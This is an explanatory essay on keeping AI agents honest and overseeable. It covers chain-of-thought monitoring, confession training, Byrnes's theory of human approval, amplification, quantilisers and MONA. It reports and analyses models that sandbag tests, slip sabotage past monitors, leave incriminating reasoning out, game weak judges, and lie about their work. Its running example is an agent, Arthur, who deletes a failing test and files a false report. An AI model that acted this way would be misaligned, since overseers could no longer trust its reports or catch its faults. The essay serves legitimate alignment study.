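Some developers therefore let monitors read the chain of thought but hide it from the graders that set the reward. OpenAI recommended this in guidelines for reinforcement learning on 29 September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The guidelines still call for penalties when a model tries to exploit its test environment. Hiding the chain of thought from graders is close to the reverse of internal approval direction. Arthur's reward depends on what he does, and to keep his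 written reasons useful as evidence, nobody rewards or punishes them.

Developers have found this separation hard to maintain. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses OpenAI's discovery that graders had seen the reasoning of several recent models during part of their training. Anthropic had made the same mistake in 8% of the training episodes for three of its models, and Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists two earlier incidents at Anthropic.

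OpenAI concluded that its own mistake had probably done little harm. Seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and the models' monitorability stayed about the same. Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed but thought these checks could miss a rare effect. The affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts used to train GPT-5.4 Thinking. If the model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of those and lost reward for it, that would affect only about 15 in every million attempts (the review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently by mistake). But training runs are so large that this might be enough to suppress such remarks. The reviewer put the chance that something like this had happened at perhaps 3%.

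The reviewer also doubted that hiding the reasoning from graders would be enough. Training on a model's final answers can change how it reasons in writing, and a new model trained on an older model's outputs may pick up the older one's habits.

OpenAI had earlier found that reinforcement learning, at the scale it was then using, did not seem to make models much harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* also described models' poor control over what they wrote as reassuring. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, controls its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol did and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being caught, and it sometimes got sabotage past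 OpenAI's monitors. Those conditions were artificial, but *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's technical documentation as reporting that monitorability also declined on its standard tests.

OpenAI also considers Astra better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. It may well behave better, but if the monitors relied partly on its reasoning, a model that reveals less would also get fewer flags. A similar uncertainty affects OpenAI's measure of verbalized metagaming, in which a model writes about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication to emphasise that the measure covers only what the model writes in its chain of thought. A rating-seeker that left such thoughts out would therefore score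 well.

Future designs may put less of the reasoning into words. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) says experts were alarmed that Astra uses looped transformers, which run information through the same layers repeatedly. They mainly feared that other companies would take the technique further until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. In November, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), it wants the first threshold to depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

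### A report rewarded only for honesty

Hugh could ask Arthur afterwards what he did, instead of grading his reasoning along the way. Arthur has a motive to lie if his answer affects his rating for the job. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to remove that motive. After the model gives its main answer, it is asked for a confession that lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any doubts or difficult judgement calls. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty and completeness, and that score never changes the reward for the main answer.

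Suppose Arthur deletes the failing test and his false report earns a reward of 0.9. He keeps that reward no matter what he confesses afterward. If he admits the deletion and points to the missing line, he also earns a reward for the confession.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it in situations designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to admit it in 4.4% of all cases. The share of breaches that went unadmitted is higher. For example, if the model had broken its instructions in a fifth of cases, it would have failed to admit 22% of its breaches. OpenAI says that most of the unadmitted breaches came from real confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or a mistake the model hadn't noticed.

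*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. When the model had behaved well, training made little difference, because its confessions usually reported this or mentioned no misconduct even before training. When it had behaved badly, its confessions were much more likely after training to name the instruction it had broken instead of expressing uncertainty.

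The apparent exception was a test of sandbagging, or doing badly on purpose. The model had learned that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. In most of the cases counted as failures to confess, it admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't say that it had done so to stay under the limit. Barak and colleagues regard these cases as borderline, but they matter to anyone who wants to approve of an agent's reasons, because the model left out its motive.

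Unlike chain-of-thought monitoring, confessions still work when the model writes no reasoning before its answer. Their fixed form is a weakness, since a model may answer honestly about everything on the list and never mention a problem that nobody thought to ask about. Barak and colleagues also gave confessions to a monitor that had to work out what had influenced a model's answer, such as a hint. In many cases the monitor did worse with the confession than with the chain of thought, though in some the confession helped.

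Confession training adjusts the same network that does the task, so it could in principle affect how the model does the task. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by putting an honest second persona in a small set of added weights. These weights are switched off while the main model answers, so training the persona can't change the main model's behavior. The paper describes an earlier experiment in which models trained to admit simple factual mistakes also became more likely to admit hidden objectives.

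### The same judge at both levels

A judge can make mistakes when assessing whether a confession is honest. OpenAI tested the effect of a poor judge by asking a model for texts with a set number of words in each sentence, and using a weaker model that was bad at counting to judge both the answers and the confessions. The model being trained soon began writing "(12)" after sentences that didn't have twelve words. The judge accepted these labels, so its assessments of the answers became less accurate as training went on. But the confessions became more accurate, and by the end they reported nearly every failure.

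This is the most direct evidence against the claim that a rater's errors simply move to the next level. The judge was equally weak in both roles, but the model exploited it in only one of them. Barak and colleagues explain this by comparing the expected reward of each strategy. If a model has a 10% chance of writing a program that passes its tests honestly and a 50% chance of passing by cheating, cheating earns more reward on average. In the confession, the model could deny having cheated, and the judge might believe the denial half the time. But if the model can show exactly how it cheated, and the judge accepts this more than half the time, admitting it earns more reward. This can work even if the judge is easy to fool, as long as an honest admission is easier to check than the original work.

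A commenter replying to *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance* thought its argument probably holds today but would not for much longer. If an AI knows which false statements it can get away with, it can say that everything is fine, or admit to something trivial and call it the worst thing it did. Checking that claim is as hard as checking the original work. The confession judge then has the same blind spot as the rater, and the objection applies again in full.

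The balance between honesty and bluffing can also shift during training. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained models on logic problems, computer code and school arithmetic, with rewards that could favour either. They track a ratio that is above 1 when honesty is expected to earn more reward than bluffing at the start. Honesty did not collapse in any run that started above 1. In runs that started slightly below 1, honesty could survive if the model improved at the task quickly enough for honesty to start earning more reward. On one kind of logic problem, models that began with generous rewards for honesty were still at least 67% honest after the researchers cut those rewards. The same model trained on the lower rewards from the start fell to between 4% and 15% honest.

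Raising the reward for honesty indefinitely doesn't solve the problem either. When the ratio was 3, both code models called about half of all correct programs faulty. A judge who rewards admissions too readily might likewise train Arthur to confess to things he hasn't done. When honesty collapsed on a simpler set of logic problems, the researchers could still read the truth from the model's internal state, using a probe they had fitted before training, so the model still had the information but no longer reported it in its answers.

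Honest reporting is still a problem for the most capable systems. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 partly because it wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, according to an interview with a company official quoted in Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. A confession could help Hugh with that kind of failure, because Arthur knows which contracts he opened and which test he deleted. It would help less with the old failing test that Arthur and Hugh both thought was irrelevant to the repair. Arthur would honestly report that he had followed every instruction, and Hugh wouldn't learn about the double refund unless Arthur happened to list the deletion among his doubts.

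## Human pride as an example of valuing real approval

OpenAI's confessions reward honesty, but many people are honest even when it puts them at a disadvantage. Steven Byrnes thinks pride partly explains this and is an example of approval direction in human minds. In March 2026, in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, he described a man called Alex (not the model in Cotra's story) who greatly admires a man called Hugh. Hugh prizes honesty, and Alex would love to hear Hugh call him honest, but he would not want to win that praise by tricking Hugh.

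If Alex only planned for Hugh's future approval, he wouldn't object to a trick that was sure to work. According to Byrnes, Alex objects because he also imagines Hugh reacting to each plan while Alex is still considering it.

### The Hugh in Alex's head

Suppose Alex is a reporter and Hugh is his editor. Alex could improve a dull article with an invented quotation that Hugh would love and could never check. On Byrnes's account, his thinking would go like this:

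1. Alex thinks of the plan and sees that it would impress Hugh.
2. He imagines what Hugh would think of the plan itself. The imagined Hugh knows that the quotation is false and is appalled.
3. This makes Alex feel bad immediately, before he has done anything.
4. The plan now seems unattractive, so he drops it.

This is Demski's idea of judging each plan by the present rater. The imagined Hugh is also better informed than the real one, because he knows everything Alex knows about the plan, including the reason for it. His verdict is therefore close to both the informed rating and approval for approved reasons, and nobody has to inspect logs to get it. But he can't catch a mistake that Alex hasn't noticed.

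Byrnes concedes that Alex might deceive Hugh anyway. Other considerations can outweigh the imagined disapproval. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the prospect of praise adds 6 to the plan's appeal and the imagined Hugh's disgust subtracts 9. The total is −3, so Alex drops the plan. If his job also depended on the article, and that added 5, the total would be 2 and he would invent the quotation. In Christiano's design, only Hugh's judgement counts, so an approval-directed agent would be more consistent than Alex if its imagined Hugh were accurate, but nothing else would restrain it if its imagined Hugh were wrong.

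### Approval Reward

Byrnes attributes Alex's bad feeling to an innate drive that he calls Approval Reward. This is an unconfirmed hypothesis about the human brain. He uses "reward" as AI researchers do, so it can be negative as well as positive.

In *Social drives 2* (November 2025), Byrnes proposes that the signal is strongest when a friend or idol is dealing with you and has feelings about you or what you are doing. You feel good if they seem pleased and bad if they seem displeased. He thinks the brain then generalises from these encounters, so that imagining the other person's reaction produces a weaker version of the same feeling. He calls the pleasant version pride.

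Imagined approval is weaker than real approval, but it is available at any moment. Byrnes wouldn't be surprised if a typical person turned their attention to it 10,000 times a day, mostly without noticing. For example, when someone important to him compliments one of his blog posts, he feels a strong urge to reread the post. He thinks this is because he is imagining that person enjoying each paragraph.

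This mechanism doesn't favour honesty in particular. People whose friends like baggy jeans feel proud of wearing them, and people who admire ruthlessness can be proud of being ruthless. Byrnes says the same drive also causes sycophancy, sugar-coating and lying to avoid blame. Alex is honest because he admires someone he believes values honesty. If the real Hugh invents quotations himself, Alex will stay just as honest until he finds out.

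### A reward that depends on thoughts

Approval Reward differs from the rewards developers normally give AI systems, which depend on what the system does. In *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (December 2025), Byrnes imagines secretly pressing a reward button whenever he notices his robot following the rules. He expects the robot to acquire a "desire to be noticed following the rules", rather than pride in following them, and to break them when it can do so unobserved.

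A button like this rewards the robot only when Byrnes sees it behaving well, and does nothing when the robot merely considers a trick. Approval Reward can penalise a trick while a person is still thinking about it. Byrnes compares the brain's reward function to a mind-reader because it responds to the content of Alex's thoughts and plans, which his real friends and idols can't see.

A grader who rates a model's chain of thought sees only what the model writes down, whereas Alex's reward comes from the thoughts themselves. To give an AI a true equivalent of Approval Reward, developers would have to build a reward function that could recognise what the AI was thinking.

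### How the brain might do it

Byrnes first proposed a mechanism in 2024, in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*. The difficulty is that the reward system is old and simple, while a thought such as "Hugh is impressed with me" depends on things Alex has learned during his life. Byrnes divides the brain into parts that learn from scratch, such as the cortex, and parts whose wiring is mostly innate, such as the brainstem and hypothalamus. The innate parts supply rewards but know nothing about Hugh or newspapers. He suggests that they work out what Hugh feels in the following way:

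1. Innate detectors respond to signs of another person, such as a face, a voice or eye contact. Through learning, the thought of a person comes to trigger the same response.
2. The brain then stops attending to its own bodily feelings for a fraction of a second. Any feeling the cortex represents at that moment is likely to be one it associates with the other person.
3. The innate parts already recognise basic feelings such as pleasure and displeasure. If the other person counts as a friend, that person's apparent pleasure produces a positive reward and their apparent displeasure a negative one.
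4. The reward is larger when the encounter feels important.

So far, this would explain why Alex wants Hugh to be happy, which Byrnes calls Sympathy Reward. In *Social drives 1*, he distinguishes this from Approval Reward, the wish to be liked and given credit, but he thinks one circuit produces both. Alex's circuit responds strongly when Hugh looks him in the eye or says his name, and Hugh is nearly always thinking about Alex at those moments. The circuit therefore gets much of its training from what Hugh feels about Alex in particular.

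The evidence for all this is mostly indirect. Byrnes draws on known features of the brain, but his case for the circuit rests largely on how well it would explain everyday behaviour, including his own. He cites experiments in which rats freed other rats from restraints, but only rats they were friendly with, and he notes that simpler mechanisms could explain this, such as rats finding another rat's happy squeak rewarding. He also suggests, as a simple theory he likes, that sociopaths have little or no Approval Reward because their bodies respond weakly to important encounters. He predicts that people who are hard to excite will tend to care more about status relative to compassion, but says he hasn't checked.

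He acknowledges that this is speculative. He was confident about the division of the brain and the innate detectors, but described his examples of social instincts as "oversimplified at best". As far as he knows, nobody has located the groups of neurons that would mark someone as a friend or an enemy. In May, he posted a third version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026) as a preprint, a paper made public before peer review. In June, he added a note to an older essay, *Valence & Liking / Admiring*, advising people not to bother reading it because his later work had replaced most of it.

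Byrnes used to think people want approval from those they admire. He now thinks they want it from those whose reactions feel important, which would include an intimidating boss. If so, Alex's conscience could come from whoever has the most power over him, as well as from the people he thinks are good.

### When nobody will find out

Alex could be honest out of pride, or because a reputation for honesty brings status. The two motives usually lead to the same behaviour, but they can differ. Suppose Alex finds a serious mistake in an article that Hugh loved. Nobody else will ever notice it, and Hugh will think less of Alex if he reports it. A reporter who wants Hugh's future esteem will keep quiet, but one who takes pride in his honesty has a reason to speak up, because keeping quiet would make him think of himself as someone who hides mistakes.

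Byrnes believes some people act this way. They sometimes follow their self-image when they are highly confident that nobody will find out, or even when they expect the people they care about most to despise them for it. He says this motive grows out of a lifetime of other people's approval but is "definitely NOT the same" as planning to get more approval later.

Byrnes compares the feeling behind it to sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside. Knowing that the spider can't get out doesn't immediately stop you feeling anxious, just as knowing that Hugh will never find out doesn't immediately stop a lie from feeling shameful. But Byrnes acknowledges that this comparison supports only a short-term effect. Someone who sat on the box every day for a year would probably stop worrying about the spider. A reporter who got away with a hundred invented quotations might also stop feeling ashamed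 of them.

Later in 2026, in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes debated this through a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist notes that when Byrnes is tempted to lie, he imagines getting caught. A superintelligent AI could devise lies for which getting caught was almost inconceivable, so nothing would hold it back. The optimist replies that Byrnes dreads being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't mind, but is hardly bothered by disagreeing in public with someone who will think less of him for it, provided he is sure he is right. The optimist concludes that Byrnes must really care about being honest and correct.

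This is reasonable evidence that his honesty isn't just a way to be liked. But it comes from one man examining his own motives, and people are often wrong about theirs. Byrnes concludes that some motives of this kind could survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only in certain setups.

### An imagined rater can be wrong

In the March essay, Byrnes raises two difficulties, both from Demski, for any AI that works like Alex. A learned stand-in for the rater may come to differ from the rater, and it can't evaluate ideas that the rater doesn't understand.

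Byrnes lists several ways people can avoid feeling disapproval, and these show how the stand-in can go wrong. They can avoid thinking about the person who disapproves, come to see that person as unimportant or as an enemy, or believe that the person approves when they don't. Because disapproval is unpleasant, people have a motive to do all these things, so the errors in Alex's imagined Hugh are likely to favour what Alex already wants to do. Powerful people can also surround themselves with flatterers, and Byrnes thinks Approval Reward is one reason they do.

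People can even replace the rater. A reader of Byrnes's December essay worried that an AI could tamper with the internal part that supplies approval, and suggested that humans are safe from this because they can't edit their own minds. Another reader claimed to have done something like it by swapping an abstract imagined judge for a fictional character. This reader then began to feel proud of acting selfishly, which had almost never happened before. This is only one person's report, but it describes a person choosing a more generous rater. Byrnes told the first reader that he had "strong concerns" that Approval Reward wouldn't work in a very capable AI, but no proof that it couldn't.

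A commenter on the March essay asked what would correct an imagined rater who had drifted away from what is actually good. Someone trying to please a living editor will eventually hear what the editor thinks, but someone trying to please a cartoon character never gets that feedback. Byrnes answered that he wasn't proposing a plan. He studies human motives to learn how they work, much as the Wright brothers learned from soaring birds without building a plane that looked like one. That is a fair account of his aims, but it doesn't answer the objection. His pessimist later made a similar point, that people go wrong when they are isolated or have unchecked power. The optimist hoped that designers might find the reason and adjust it in an AI, but the pessimist doubted it.

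### Ideas Hugh cannot judge

The same commenter asked whether the second difficulty also affects people, suggesting that the cleverest people may go into mathematics because others can check their results, and avoid fields like philosophy where good work is hard to recognise. The commenter argued that if approval also limits what people can do, the human example doesn't show that an AI could escape the problem.

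Byrnes replied that he had meant something narrower. A physicist might take pride in acting in a way that Jesus or a cartoon character would approve of. Neither can supervise the physicist's work by assessing ideas in string theory, but their imagined approval can still affect how the physicist behaves.

His reply suggests a more modest job for the imagined rater. An imagined Hugh who knows no physics can still object to faking a result, because the physicist knows it is fake. He can't tell her which theory to work on, so her ideas have to come from elsewhere, such as curiosity and training. In chess, an Arthur built like this could find the thirty-move sacrifice by his own methods, while his imagined Hugh made sure he didn't cheat or misreport the risks. But Arthur would then have goals and judgements that didn't come from Hugh, and someone would have to make sure those were safe too.

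Another commenter proposed rewarding the AI for explaining its ideas until a simulated human understood them. If an idea is sound, the AI must have built it from simpler ones, which it could explain in turn. This might help with some unfamiliar concepts, but it would also reward misleading explanations that made the simulated human feel he understood.

### Do human beings prove that it is possible?

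Byrnes thinks the example makes approval direction more credible. The idea had only sounded plausible before, but if Alex's kind of pride is real, at least one kind of powerful general intelligence can work this way. Even if only a few people sometimes act from pride to their own detriment, a brain can do it, and researchers can try to find out how.

Getting from there to a safe AI is much harder. Byrnes argues that at least some people make the world better on balance, and that AI systems could all resemble those people instead of reproducing the full human range. The commenter who had asked about drift answered that these people may do good partly because of their limits, including limited intelligence. A developer could limit an AI in the same way, but someone else would copy the design and remove the limit. Another commenter thought the important limits might instead be having a body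 and growing up among others of similar ability, since a person with terrible aims can do little alone and has to win other people's cooperation.

That commenter also suspected that Approval Reward is a stand-in for long-term cooperation. If Alex tricks Hugh and Hugh finds out, Alex has made an enemy, so people who need one another benefit from being honest. This may well be why humans evolved the drive, but that doesn't mean the drive works only when cooperation is useful. People enjoy sweet food even when they don't need the calories. The objection is stronger as a warning about a mind that can examine and change its own drives, since such a mind might drop a drive that no longer served it.

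An AI might also care about approval from the wrong source. One reader of the December essay observed that people don't care whether birds approve of their lunch. An AI might regard humans in much the same way and care more about the approval of other AIs. Its values could then drift along with theirs.

Another participant in that discussion thought that even a reliable desire for human approval would be a poor aim for a superintelligence, like maximising smiles when people want to be happy. Byrnes's pessimist agrees, and imagines an AI that brainwashes people into adoring it and then alters their brains so that they can adore it more. An AI that consulted its imagined present-day Hugh would reject this plan, because he would be horrified by it. But Byrnes says Approval Reward produces both motives in people, who feel proud of what they are doing now and also want to impress real people in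 the future. An AI could easily end up with too much of the second motive.

### From Hugh's approval to honesty

At the end of the March essay, Byrnes says he doesn't know whether the human example can solve the two difficulties or lead to safe AI. In his later notes, he says he still has no great plan for controlling such an AI's motives. He has also become doubtful about the route Alex took.

Byrnes now distinguishes two ways of becoming proud of something. In the "person-first" route, Bob might become a proud wine expert because people he admires love wine. In the "desire-first" route, he might love drinking wine, come to admire others who share his enthusiasm, and then take pride in being like them.

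Alex's honesty is person-first, and Byrnes expects this route to go wrong in an AI. The AI would learn from occasions when Hugh expressed approval, and it might not have been honest on all of them. Seeming honest is also easier to learn than being honest, because Hugh reacts to how the AI appears to him. Byrnes therefore expects training to produce an AI that wants status and will lie to get it. This is the identification problem again, and is close to Turner's worry about the boy who cares about his mother's evaluation of his work.

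Byrnes prefers to start with a dislike of being confused and a delight in understanding things. He thinks this is how he became so scrupulous about honesty. Curiosity alone would not be enough, since any capable agent wants accurate beliefs and can still lie about them. It has to develop into pride in telling other people the truth, and Byrnes is unsure how this happens in humans. He admits that he may like the idea partly because it is familiar, and the pessimist he gives voice to finds the arrangement terrifyingly convoluted.

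He would still give the AI some desire for approval from real people, because it is meant to share its insights with them. In his sketch, programmers would find and label the AI's concepts of human emotions, make sure it used those concepts when dealing with people, and let people respond to its work in ordinary conversation. The programmers could also choose whose approval the AI cared about, whereas parents can't choose this for their teenagers. He hasn't worked out how strong each motive should be, or how to keep the labels accurate as the AI learns.

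## Better-informed raters and weaker search

Byrnes hopes to find a better motive to give an AI. Other researchers leave Arthur's motive alone and change his circumstances. Even an Arthur who cares only about ratings will do little damage if Hugh rarely misjudges him, or if Arthur is unlikely to find the actions Hugh misjudges. Informed oversight, amplification and debate are meant to make Hugh's errors rarer, while small action sets, quantilisers and MONA are meant to make them harder to exploit.

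### A clever rater can still be uninformed

Christiano thought Hugh should ideally be smarter than whatever proposes the actions. But a smarter Hugh may still not know something that Arthur knows. Suppose Arthur multiplies the primes 83 and 97 and shows Hugh only the product, 8,051. To find the factors, Hugh has to try one prime after another, and he succeeds on the 23rd attempt. If each prime had 300 digits, no known method would let him find them on ordinary computers in his lifetime, no matter how much smarter than Arthur he was. A flaw hidden in a program can put Hugh in the same position, because whoever planted it knows where it is and Hugh has to look for it.

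Hugh can also miss an argument because Arthur has spent longer looking. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an hour's thought gives Arthur a 0.1% chance of discovering a certain weakness in the shop's payment program. Hugh is ten times better at this, so an hour gives him a 1% chance. If Arthur's training amounted to 5,000 hours of work on such programs, he has a 99.3% chance of knowing the weakness. Hugh has ten hours for his review, which gives him a 9.6% chance of finding it.

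Informed oversight would close this gap by giving Hugh whatever Arthur knows that bears on the action. Sometimes this is as easy as reading the logs or requiring Arthur to hand over the two factors with the product. Hugh can also give low ratings to actions he can't check, so that Arthur has a reason to supply evidence that is easy to verify. To the extent that this works, Hugh's rating is the informed rating. It doesn't work if Arthur's knowledge is spread across the numbers inside a network, because Hugh would then need the honest reporter that Christiano, Cotra and Xu were looking for. Giving low ratings to actions he can't check also discourages good actions that Arthur can't explain, such as the chess sacrifice, and Hugh can still use a bad rating scale.

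### Amplification

Christiano's plan for keeping Hugh ahead of Arthur was to let him use earlier versions of Arthur as assistants. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, writes Amp(M) for a person who answers a question with access to a model M. Amplification repeats a simple loop:

1. The developers start with a weak model, M₀.
2. Hugh takes a question, divides it into smaller ones, gives those to copies of M₀, and puts the answers together. This is Amp(M₀).
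3. The developers use Amp(M₀) to train a better model, M₁.
4. Hugh now works with copies of M₁, which makes him more capable, and the developers use Amp(M₁) to train M₂.

Suppose Hugh has to rate Arthur's report on the payment program. He asks one assistant to compare the test file with last week's version, another to explain what each missing test checked, and a third to work out what happens to a customer who cancels on the last day of the month. Each job is easy, and together they reveal the double refund that Hugh missed when he read the report without help. Hubinger notes that the model can also replace the human rater for a fixed share of the questions, or whenever its confidence in the answer is high.

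The loop can fail if a question can't be broken into smaller ones. Hubinger's example is a problem that takes a flash of insight, which a large group of people working on small pieces may never have. Small errors can also add up. If Hugh's conclusion depends on 50 answers and each is right 99% of the time, all 50 will be right only 61% of the time. He could put every question to three assistants and take the majority answer, which would raise this to 98.5% if they made their mistakes independently. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and if they always did, asking three would be no better than asking one.

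### Assistants who also want approval

Developers can use the amplified Hugh in two ways. In imitative amplification, they train the next model to give the answers Hugh and his assistants would give. Hubinger explains that with unlimited training this would approach an enormous tree of people consulting one another, which Christiano calls HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". In approval-based amplification, they train the next model to produce whatever Hugh and his assistants would rate highest.

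Approval-based amplification is closer to Christiano's original agent, but Hubinger finds it much harder to vouch for. The tree it approaches includes models as well as people. At the top, a model tries to win the approval of a person whose assistant was trained to win the approval of another person with an older assistant, and so on down. Any of these models may have learned to game its ratings, so Hubinger thinks it would be difficult to guarantee that the whole tree does what people want.

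In the payment program example, an early Arthur might have learned to call a test file complete when only old failing tests were missing, because Hugh, working alone, liked tidy summaries. Hugh later asks copies of this Arthur whether his successor's test file is complete. They say it is, so he gives the successor's deletion a high rating. The copies have repeated Hugh's original mistake back to him, and he is now more confident in it.

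Hubinger would add a safety check in which the amplified Hugh estimates the chance that the new model will do something catastrophic, and training lowers that estimate. If Hugh checked only occasionally, he might have to catch a model that had already learned to hide things. Training on his estimate throughout could keep the model from learning this, but it could also produce a model whose inner workings are too obscure for him to find the fault. Hubinger thinks rewarding approval makes this more likely, because it gives the model a direct incentive to fool Hugh. But a model trained to be useful to Hugh might also give him better information and so make him a better judge.

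Hubinger gives a similarly mixed assessment of how useful the resulting system would be. People often recognise a good idea that they couldn't have thought of, so approval can reward answers better than any that Hugh would have written. It can also reward ideas that sound good but turn out to be worthless. The developers will notice if these ideas fail quickly, but approval-based amplification will look better than it is if they take years to fail.

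Hubinger mentions an option that would bring back the safer tree. Before seeing the model's answer, Hugh could decide what he would have done himself, then rate the answer by how close it comes. Persuasiveness would no longer raise an answer's rating. But Hugh would also mark down brilliant answers he hadn't thought of, and rewarding those answers was the reason for preferring approval to imitation.

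If amplification works, Hugh's rating moves closer to both the informed rating and the reflective rating, because his assistants collect facts and do much of the thinking. The errors most likely to remain are those he shares with all his assistants.

### Small action sets

Designers can give Arthur fewer opportunities to exploit Hugh's judgement instead of improving it. The simplest way is to let Arthur choose from a short list, which is unlikely to contain one of the rare actions that would fool Hugh. The list should also stay the same. If one action in 10,000 would fool Hugh and Arthur got 20 new actions for each of 500 decisions, he would have a 63% chance of getting at least one that would fool Hugh. With a fixed list, the designers can spend a week examining every entry, which brings Hugh's ratings close to the informed rating.

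Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, discuss a restriction of this kind on systems that manage data centres. Such a system can act freely within limits that engineers consider safe. They think the same approach would be difficult in less structured settings, because there are usually many ways to get a particular result. Designers could stop an agent from permanently deleting files, for instance, but it might overwrite them instead.

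A short list of actions also permits very many plans. A keyboard has roughly a hundred keys, none of them dangerous, but people can type any computer virus on it. To limit Arthur's plans as well as his individual actions, the designers would have to keep both the list and the job short, and then he couldn't do much of the work people want from a general assistant.

### Quantilisers

A quantiliser keeps the long list but doesn't take the top-rated action. Jessica Taylor proposed the design in a 2015 paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives her example of a system that is told to make money on the stock market, with a goal that ignores whether it accidentally causes a crash. A search for the most profitable strategy might well find one that causes a crash. Ordinary traders make less money but rarely cause crashes.

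The designers choose a trusted source of actions, such as a model that imitates careful human workers. Let D(a) be the probability that this source produces action *a*. The quantiliser ranks the actions by Hugh's rating, keeps the top-rated ones whose probabilities add up to q, and picks one of those at random, in proportion to D(a). If q is 1, it imitates the workers. As q gets smaller, it behaves more like an agent that always takes the top-rated action the workers might conceivably take.

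The quantiliser's probability of choosing an action, Q(a), can never be more than D(a)/q. If c(a) is the harm an action does, and harm is never negative, then the expected harm is

Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a) c(a).

On average, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 does at most 100 times as much harm as the workers it imitates. This holds however badly Hugh misjudges the actions, because his ratings don't appear in the bound.

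Suppose the trusted workers cause a disaster once in 10,000 jobs, and Hugh mistakenly gives the disasters his highest ratings. The table shows how likely a disaster becomes in this worst case. It also shows how much true value the quantiliser would gain at each step of the earlier ten-step job if Hugh made only ordinary errors, with a standard deviation of 1.

| Fraction q | Chance of disaster, worst case | True value gained per step |
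|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0.01% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 1.24 |
| 0.01 | 1% | 1.88 |
| 0.001 | 10% | 2.38 |
| 0.0001 | 100% | 2.80 |

The possible danger grows tenfold with each row, but the gains shrink as the fraction gets smaller. A designer who stopped at 0.1 would get 44% of the value in the last row with a thousandth of the possible danger.

Everitt and colleagues obtained a related result in their 2017 work on corrupted rewards, using an agent that picks at random among situations that all appear to give a high reward. Suppose 1,000 situations each show a reward of at least 0.9, but 100 are corrupt and really worth nothing. An agent that spreads its time evenly over all 1,000 gets an average true reward of at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, while one that goes to the highest displayed reward may spend all its time in a corrupt situation and get nothing. The guarantee becomes much weaker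 if the agent can't stay in high-reward situations for long.

Both results depend on mistakes being rare in whatever the agent samples from, so quantilising protects better against unusual disasters than against common mistakes that the rater overlooks. Carey (2019), in *When to use quantilization*, states the assumption in terms of a teacher, who may forget to mention some possible failures but shouldn't leave out the mistakes he often makes himself. Hugh's old failing test doesn't fit this assumption. Suppose 5% of good programmers would delete it, and Hugh gives their tidy reports his highest ratings. A quantiliser with a q of 0.05 would then delete it every time.

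The bound also weakens when Arthur makes many decisions. If he quantilises ten steps separately with a q of 0.1, each step can be up to ten times as likely as it was among the workers, so a particular harmful sequence of ten steps can be up to 10 billion times as likely. He could avoid this by sampling whole plans and quantilising only once, but Hugh would then have to judge whole plans.

LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantiliser as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design, and a participant in a discussion on Forethought's newsletter says how to train one is an open problem. A rough version could draw 100 proposals from a model that imitates trusted workers, and pick at random from the ten Hugh rates highest. Farquhar and colleagues point out that someone still has to decide whom to imitate and what fraction is safe to pick from. A quantiliser can't pick actions its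 trusted source never produces, so one based on Hugh's chess club will find the thirty-move sacrifice only if someone at the club might play it.

### MONA

A quantiliser limits how hard an agent searches at each decision, while MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) limits how far ahead training can reward the agent for planning. Farquhar and colleagues developed MONA at Google DeepMind and cite Christiano's approval-directed agents as having a similar aim.

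Reward hacking can be single-step or multi-step. In a single-step hack, an agent takes one bad action that gets a high reward. In a multi-step hack, the agent needs at least two steps, and no single step would be enough alone. For example, Arthur might write very easy tests on Monday so that a poor program can pass them on Tuesday.

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the agent to maximise the return described earlier, rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …, so Monday's action gets credit for Tuesday's reward. When the agent chooses an action aₜ in state sₜ, MONA trains it to maximise only

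rᴵ(sₜ, aₜ) + rᴬ(sₜ, aₜ).

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the rater's forecast of how useful the action will be later. The agent still learns to take actions that help later, but only if the rater can see why they would help.

Suppose Hugh checks whether Arthur's tests are correct but not whether they are demanding, so he rates a thorough set and an easy set 0.8 each. Arthur's program will pass 60% of the thorough tests and all of the easy ones. Ordinary training adds the pass rate to Hugh's rating, for a total of 1.4 for writing the thorough set and 1.8 for the easy set, so Arthur learns to write easy tests. MONA gives 0.8 for either set. Hugh still hasn't noticed anything wrong with the easy tests, but Arthur no longer has a reason to prefer them.

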